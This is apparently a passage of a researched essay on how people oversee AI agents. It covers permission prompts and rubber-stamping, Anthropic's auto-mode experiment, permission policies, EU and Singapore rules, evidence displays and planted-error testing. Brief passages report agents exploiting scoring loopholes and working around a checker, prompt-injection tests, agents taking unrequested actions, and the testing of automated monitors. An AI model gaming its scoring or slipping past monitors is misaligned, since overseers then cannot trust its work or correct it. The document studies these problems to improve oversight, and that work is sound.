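| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor case, the last design showed people that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether this broke the instructions.

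Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the organised version than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, almost a quarter, with either design. Half of all the requests in the study were unsafe. People may be less watchful in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless.

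### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user should refuse 30 of them. A careful user refuses exactly those 30, while a careless user refuses 30 at random without reading any and, on average, approves about 29 of the bad ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if so, even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

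The approval rate would be more informative alongside the share of requests that users should have refused. If experts reviewed a random sample and judged that users should have refused 5% of it, a 97% approval rate would mean that users wrongly approved at least 2% of all requests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people do push back, but it doesn't show that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because she prefers a different approach. If each plan contained 16 separate choices and she had a 3% chance of objecting to each one, she would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97^16) while being as strict with each choice as she is with a single request.

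Other records could help distinguish careful users from careless ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that employers look at whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, and whether they take longer over complicated requests than simple ones. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Workers who knew they were being timed could also learn to wait a few seconds before clicking. The most direct method is to plant a request that anyone paying attention should refuse.

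### Anthropic's case for automatic approval

Anthropic did this in a controlled experiment before changing how Claude Code asks for permission. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

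For the experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

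The testers had less to lose than in their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they would have had to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often to match the automated check. Adding their judgement to the check would also have helped very little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start. Even the early rate was low, so showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make them reliable.

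Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, and six in each group contained serious harm. The rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of flagged sessions with serious harm. People also choose the mode, and may use auto mode for different work.

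Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but its other two tests, as it describes them, didn't include people approving actions. In one, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the other, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so this result is mostly due to the models themselves.

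Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells Claude Code. It says that auto mode lets the agent work for longer and that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to adopt it, so some may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

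Even so, the experiment is good evidence that automated review catches obviously dangerous commands far more often than people clicking through prompts do. It doesn't show how either would handle the auditor case, where the final request looks harmless. For high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### What practitioners say they do

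People describe their own checking more favourably. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.9% said that they manually review an agent's changes, 67.0% that they check its reasoning, logs or history of actions, and 39.1% that they use another tool or agent to check the work.

These answers show which methods people use, but not how much of the work they check. A developer who reads every changed line and one who opens a single file could both truthfully say they review changes manually. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning early or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

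The researchers asked about permission requests among the 107 respondents who had noticed them or weren't sure whether they had. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate.

Anthropic's testers did much worse than these answers suggest. If 47.7% of the testers had read the dangerous prompt carefully and only they had refused it, they would have done so just 29% of the time. The two groups were different people doing different work, so this comparison can't show that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves. They might also read a request carefully and still not recognise the danger. But *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research that found a gap between what code reviewers intended to do and what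 eye tracking showed they did.

The survey is better evidence about what worries people. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

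The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Interviewees clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or had something to deliver. An agent that learned from those clicks to stop asking would wrongly treat them as consent to act without approval.

### Asking at the important moments

As the cost rule implies, the case for human approval is strongest just before an action that nobody can undo. The user may also know something that the software doesn't. For example, she might have agreed by phone to delay a payment, which neither the agent nor an automated check could have learned from the invoices.

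Asking her only at such moments gives her more time for each decision, but she may not use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore propose that people record their own view before they see what the agent recommends. If the invoice user wrote down the total she expected, she would find it harder to explain away a much higher one as an expensive month. For high-stakes decisions, they also suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

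Having to write a reason would make it harder to approve by reflex, and would leave a better record than a click. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and doesn't test these proposals on people supervising agents. It also cites early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. If an agent asked for reasons 50 times a day, many users would probably start pasting in the same sentence. Written answers are likely to be most useful when the agent rarely asks for them and the user has to answer before seeing the agent's justification, which she could otherwise repeat.

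### Setting limits instead

An alternative is to decide in advance what the agent may do and have software enforce the limits. A spending limit of €500 a week would stop the run of €45 purchases after the eleventh, regardless of who was approving them or how tired that person was. Limits can also cover outcomes. In the auditor case, the user's real instruction was about what the auditor should receive, and a system could enforce that instruction whichever steps the agent took.

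Hossain and colleagues built such a system. It records what the agent actually does and where each file came from, so a file made from raw invoice rows stays linked to them whatever it is named. Before an action with outside consequences, it compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's instructions. When the system blocked violations and uncertain cases, two agents carried out unauthorised actions in 13 of 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 without it. They also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 206 of 240 instead of 214.

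In tests with one of the agents, the system detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. It needs a complete record of the agent's actions, which many real tools may not provide. It also needs instructions clear enough to enforce, such as "totals only", which is fairly clear, rather than "don't send anything embarrassing".

Huang mentions a stricter proposal from Google DeepMind that people should not delegate a task unless software can verify the outcome. Anything vaguer would give the agent permission to act without a defined task. The proposal would rule out a lot of ordinary work, such as planning a pleasant holiday, where people often discover what they want only when they see the options.

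People may also be reluctant to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were needed for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. A second saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

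People who set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% for those with automated review and 59.6% for those who decided on every action. The difference between rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because participants approved them when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system kept asking them to decide. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan concludes that people expressed a preference without committing to a decision.

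But choosing "ask" was often sensible. The user's task included booking a ride to the airport, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride, while an "allow" rule would also have let the agent buy the lounge pass. A narrower limit, such as permission to spend up to $60 on the ride, could have allowed the ride and blocked the pass, but the study didn't include that option. It therefore shows that four broad categories protected people poorly, which doesn't mean that limits in general do.

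Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the original request, but a person who approves such an action may be extending the request.

The automated review in this study flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46.1% of them when asked. An accurate warning is of limited use if the user can approve the action anyway. A limit that blocks an action outright is safer when the user is sure she would never want it. Approval is more useful for actions she might want, depending on circumstances she can't predict.

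### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out how people should be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

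- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Nearly all of this concerns what the overseer must be able to do, so someone could have every ability on the list and still approve a decision without looking. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

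These duties do not apply yet. For systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit assessment, an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, but regulators can enforce a duty only from its application date, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market by the application date will generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

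These rules could cover an agent that ranks job applicants but normally wouldn't cover one that copies invoices. Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should oversee single operations or the overall outcome. The Act does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. That could be a reason to look at whole sequences of operations, but the Act provides no method for doing so.

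Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, first published guidance specifically on agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. These include high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible actions, such as making payments, permanently deleting data or sending messages. IMDA also suggests stopping an agent when it behaves unusually, for instance when it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. It suggests letting users add their own checkpoints too, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

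In the auditor case, a checkpoint for sending messages would stop the agent at the right moment, but whether the user noticed the problem would depend on the prompt. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, but in Hossain and colleagues' experiment the shortest prompts led to the most unsafe approvals. A short request can still be useful if it states the consequence, in this case that the attachment contains the raw invoice rows.

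The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds that organisations can require a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. It also recommends tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond, because low rejection rates and short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. A low rejection rate has the same weakness as Anthropic's 97%. IMDA advises that the system refuse an action by default when the approver can't be reached.

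## Ways to direct checks to the steps that matter

The invoice user can catch more errors by opening more rows, noticing more of the errors in the rows she opens, or choosing rows that are more likely to be wrong. Making each check take less effort also helps, because she can then do more of them. Most remedies researchers have tried do only one or two of these things, and some raise people's confidence more than their accuracy.

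### Putting the evidence next to the answer

Most of an agent's trace doesn't help someone check the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web agents in *HANSEL* and marked the steps a person would need to see. The agents took about 12 steps per run, and only about three mattered. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It opens them as live web pages, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location, correct it on the same page and get the right list, still filtered for students and sorted by price. Checking this way takes less effort, and it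 may raise the detection rate because the mistake is visible on the page.

Zhang and colleagues had 14 people check eight finished answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat interface that gave the answer and links to its sources. Both versions included the full list of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per answer to accept it or replace it with the right one.

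| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is convincing for such a small study, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants got only four more answers right out of 56, and the agent had been wrong in only two of those four cases. The accuracy figures also don't separate spotting errors from fixing them, since a participant who spotted an error but couldn't find the right answer was counted as wrong.

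Participants became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may trust the displayed evidence too much. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. People using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. They started there in almost a quarter of their successful trials, while nobody did so in a successful trial with HANSEL. Repeating a search is slow, but it can turn up something the agent missed.

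HANSEL also missed about 29 of the 211 relevant pages (it found 86.3%), and about a fifth of the pages it displayed were irrelevant. It can't show a page the agent never opened, but it can make a complete lack of evidence obvious. For example, when someone asked an agent for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a museum in Philadelphia, the agent answered from memory. HANSEL would have had no page to display, which would have given the user a good reason to doubt the answer.

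### Taking part while the agent works

HANSEL suits people who want to leave an agent alone and check its work later. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that people should instead take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their Excel agent, PISTA, first lists the choices it plans to make, such as how to treat missing values, and lets the user change them. It then pauses after changing data or a calculation, or making a choice that later steps depend on. At each pause the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects, and can correct that step without restarting the task.

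Seeing the formula can make checking much faster. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the calculation in all of them by reading it once. This doesn't check the inputs, so a formula that correctly multiplies kronor by an exchange rate will still give the wrong amount if the agent has entered the wrong rate or failed to mark the invoice as Swedish.

Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, each did two financial tasks of about 15 minutes. They used PISTA for one task and, for the other, a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done. They met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. They also identified slightly more problems with PISTA, 2.12 per session compared with 1.75, but this count includes problems that PISTA pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report completion times or a numerical measure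 of confidence.

PISTA's clearer benefit was that participants understood the agent's work better. Their explanations of what it had done and why contained an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it. Their instructions to the agent were also less than half as long with PISTA, because they could refer to one step instead of describing the whole task again.

Participants trusted PISTA more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" as a result. Sabouri and colleagues welcome the extra trust because participants had watched the work develop. But participants left almost half of the requirements unmet with either version, so they probably did not have good reason to check less. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displayed the formulas.

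Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires participation during the run rather than better review afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues for oversight during the run, because checking outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors. The PISTA experiment doesn't settle this, since it compared participation with a bare summary. A fairer test would compare PISTA with a good display of evidence after the run. For now, the kind of task is a better guide to when people should participate. Participation is more useful in a chain, or before an irreversible action, than in a batch like the invoices.

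### Dividing one judgement into several

Breaking a task into parts could help people choose better steps to check, because they can see where the agent's reasoning might have failed. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who used documents from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true. Each claim had three parts. For example, one claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it.

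All participants made a first judgement, received an AI system's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims. One group saw only its verdict, while a second also saw its answers for the three parts. A third group judged each part themselves before seeing any of the AI's answers. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

| What participants did | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
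|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Also saw its answer for each part | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Judged each part themselves first | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Judged each part and rated the documents | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Seeing the AI's steps made people easier to mislead. When people had judged a claim correctly and the AI then contradicted them, those who saw only its verdict kept their answer 73% of the time, compared with 47% for those who also saw its steps. Three orderly steps apparently make a wrong verdict look more convincing, much as a reasonable-looking process persuaded people to accept wrong answers from Magentic-UI.

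Judging the parts first avoided that harm but was no better than seeing the verdict alone. He and colleagues report that it can help when the AI is wrong, and it did for two of the three misleading verdicts. On a claim about a species of moth, 26% of those who judged the parts first answered correctly, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. But on a claim about a hotel company, 15% of those who judged the parts first answered correctly, compared with 33% of those who saw only the verdict. Across all three claims, the two groups were about equally accurate. When the AI was right, judging the parts made people less accurate.

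Asking people to rate the documents, which was meant to make them read carefully, increased mental effort and lowered accuracy further. People who judged the individual parts more accurately did better overall (70% compared with 58%), though they may just have been better at checking facts. So breaking up a task is likely to help only if people can judge the parts well, and filling in an extra form can use up the attention they need for that.

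### Editing the plan or supervising the work

A second experiment led by He, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), studied user involvement before and during an agent's work. In a simulation, 248 people were given six everyday tasks and an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

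Three of the six plans had flaws, but most people trusted the flawed ones. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted each flawed plan. The flaws were easy to miss. In one task, the user wanted two currency transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. Someone who compared the plan with the request would have found both transactions and had no obvious reason to object.

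Editing helped a little with this plan. Nobody who had to use the original completed the task correctly, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also edited plans that needed no changes. The average quality of the three perfect plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate was roughly 90% among people who used the original plan and 75% or 82% among those who could edit it.

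Supervising the actions helped most when the agent had a good plan but carried it out badly. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 22% or 23% of participants who supervised the actions got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who didn't supervise them.

Across all six tasks, involvement made no reliable difference to success but made the work more demanding. The success rate was 54% for people with no involvement and 56% for those involved in both stages. He and colleagues recommend adapting involvement to the task and the person. The results suggest asking people for help when an outcome is easy to compare with the request, such as an itinerary with fixed dates, and being slower to invite changes to a plan that may already be right.

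### What the agent reports about its own work

An agent can direct attention to likely errors by marking the steps it is unsure about. Suppose it gets 20 of 1,000 rows wrong and marks 100 rows as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. A user who checks the marked rows will look at 12 errors, compared with about two if she checked 100 rows at random. But the other eight errors are in the 900 unmarked rows, which she may now check less carefully because the agent seemed sure of them. If the agent put the same warning on every row, it would not help her choose which ones to check.

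Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that cues such as "I'm not sure…" encourage people to verify an answer. In an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, they found that verification improved the user experience. People who verified answers through the agent's explanation found the process more seamless than those who checked its sources, but reported less trust and reliance. Lower trust is useful only if people trust the agent less when it is wrong, because distrusting every answer equally doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

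Marking suspicious items can also help some people more than others. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave some students and airport screeners an aid that marked possible guns and knives with a red frame. The students found weapons more reliably with the aid than without it, but the professional screeners did not. Chavaillaz and colleagues also note that a frame around one object may lead people to miss another object without a frame.

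A list of assumptions is more informative than a general expression of doubt. If the invoice agent lists that it treated every amount as euros, a user who knows that one supplier is Swedish can reject that assumption in a second. PISTA's editable list of choices works similarly, and several participants said it had flagged discrepancies they would have missed. Such a list has to be short, and it can include only assumptions the agent has identified as such.

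Honest reports of failed or skipped steps can be just as useful. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes research agents that sometimes exploited loopholes in how their work was scored. In two of four such incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their notes before the operator noticed it in the scores. Some agents also reported that a checking program they were given was broken and explained how they had worked around it. Reading those notes took little effort and helped find problems, but it would not have been enough in the other two incidents.

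An agent can also stop and ask the user. If it asks "Which day's exchange rate should I use for invoice 31?", the user learns that the invoice is in a foreign currency. In the Seattle Aquarium task, one of the two people who noticed the agent's assumption about residency did so because the agent asked. Asking interrupts the user, however, and an agent will ask only about problems it has recognised, so one that mistook kronor for euros would not ask about the currency.

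All of these remedies have the same weakness, because an agent that chooses what to show also chooses what the user is likely to check. Suppose it shows, as examples, the five rows it copied most confidently. The user will probably find them correct, even if four of the other 35 are wrong. This can happen even when the agent isn't hiding anything.

Training could make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to the people judging it. The remaining errors are then more likely to be ones those people can't see. An invoice agent trained on users' approval could likewise learn to pick convincing examples, so users should check at least some rows that the agent had no part in choosing.

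### Choosing rows at random

A random draw is the simplest way to take that choice away from the agent. The user, or software that the agent can't control, should draw the row numbers after the agent has finished. If the agent had the numbers in advance, it could take more care with those rows, and they would no longer be representative. The user must also check the rows drawn, without swapping a long or badly scanned invoice for an easier one.

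Choosing rows at random doesn't make each check easier or help a reviewer notice an error. It also wastes effort when she already knows where the risk is, so she should check every row she has reason to suspect and a few of the others at random. The random rows can reveal kinds of error she hadn't thought of, and they give her a fair estimate of how many errors she would find if she checked all the rows she considered safe.

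### Planting known errors

To keep baggage screeners alert when real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and other weapons into the images of some passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately identifies it as artificial. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require airports to use the system.

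The system measures how well each screener detects weapons. Airports could hardly measure this with real weapons because they find so few. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below the standard must take more training. It is harder to tell whether the artificial images make screeners better at finding real weapons. Becker and colleagues describe training and monitoring as the main uses so far, and they ran their letter-search experiments partly to see whether planted targets have a direct benefit.

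In the first experiment, the researchers added 50 screens with a T to 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share of screens with a T from 10% to 25%. Students then missed fewer of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

A later experiment with 32 people used eye tracking to find out why. Participants found 75.6% of the rare targets when the session included planted ones, compared with 68.0% when it didn't. They failed to look at the target on 12.5% of the screens that had one, down from 17.8%. But the share of targets that they looked at and still missed did not change reliably. Planting seems to have helped people look in the right places without making them better at recognising what they saw. For someone checking invoices, planted errors might help remind her to look at the currency but do less to stop her misreading it.

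Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When participants searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the two, detection of the other letter did not improve. If an office planted only swapped digits, its clerks would probably get better at finding those but stay just as likely to miss a wrong currency. The best source of planted errors is probably a record of the agent's past mistakes, because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI errors may not resemble human ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected weapons in airport screening look artificial or appear in implausible places, which could make the system less effective.

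Other attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly disappointed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they had to wait before answering or could see which parts of the screen they had not looked at. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another. Having people pick the item most like a target helped, but the benefit disappeared when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. An invoice user who had to name the most suspicious row on every sheet would likewise have to decide whether that row was wrong.

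Several groups have planted errors in work that involves AI agents, but usually to test the software. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes an agent that wrote simulation code from specifications in which the researchers had planted mistakes. The agent got credit only if it logged the mistake, the relation it affected and a proposed correction. A person approved each stage by looking at plots, without reading the code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator recreated specific failures to make sure the automated tests could detect them.

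In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe similar tests of the automated monitors that watch agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. They report that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Similarly, clinical laboratories in the United States already have to analyse samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside those of real patients.

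Two experiments described earlier come close to testing the method on people who supervise agents. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure its testers' attention, but not to improve it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden defects after learning their first results, though practice may explain some of the gain. A proper test would involve planting errors in an agent's ordinary work for several months and checking whether people also caught more of its real errors.

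Such a programme would have drawbacks. Each planted error takes time to find, and the software must remove every one before anyone uses the work. People who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted errors to overstate how well people detect errors.

### Checking the 40 invoices

The invoice sheet with four mistakes is a useful test of these remedies. Instead of comparing the first five rows, the user could do the following before the agent sends the total:

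| Check | Rows to open | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count the invoices and the rows | 0 | Missing invoice 37 |
| Open every invoice from a foreign supplier | 1 | Kronor in row 31 |
| Open the five largest other amounts | 5 | Lost decimal point in row 18 |
| Open five of the remaining rows at random | 5 | Perhaps the swapped digits in row 3 |

She opens 11 of the 39 rows, or 28%. If she chose all 11 at random, she would have a 28% chance of opening each of the three wrong rows, and she wouldn't discover the missing invoice. With the targeted checks, she is certain to look at the two errors that account for nearly all of the mistake in the total. Row 3 has only a 15% chance (5/33) of being in the random draw, so she will probably miss its €90 error. If that error matters to the firm, she has to open more rows.

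The list of foreign suppliers must come from the firm's own records. If she filtered the agent's spreadsheet by currency, row 31 would not appear, because the agent recorded it in euros.

She could still open row 31 and miss the error. A HANSEL-style display could put the original invoice beside the row so she doesn't have to search for it. For the six rows she picked out as risky, she could also type the amount and currency from the invoice before the software reveals the agent's entry, and let the software compare them. That should keep the agent's answer from influencing how she reads the invoice, as seems to have happened when some students in the space-capsule experiments read their instruments. This takes longer than glancing at the row, and those experiments did not test it.

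The firm could also plant one error a month among the rows she is about to open, sometimes in the currency and sometimes in the amount, and restore the correct entry as soon as she finishes. One a month is too few to measure her detection rate well. If she found seven of 12 in a year, her true rate could be from about 28% to 85%. If ten clerks together found 70 of 120, the range for the group would narrow to about 49% to 67%. The firm could then see whether its clerks were mostly missing wrong currencies or wrong amounts, and change the display or the instructions accordingly.
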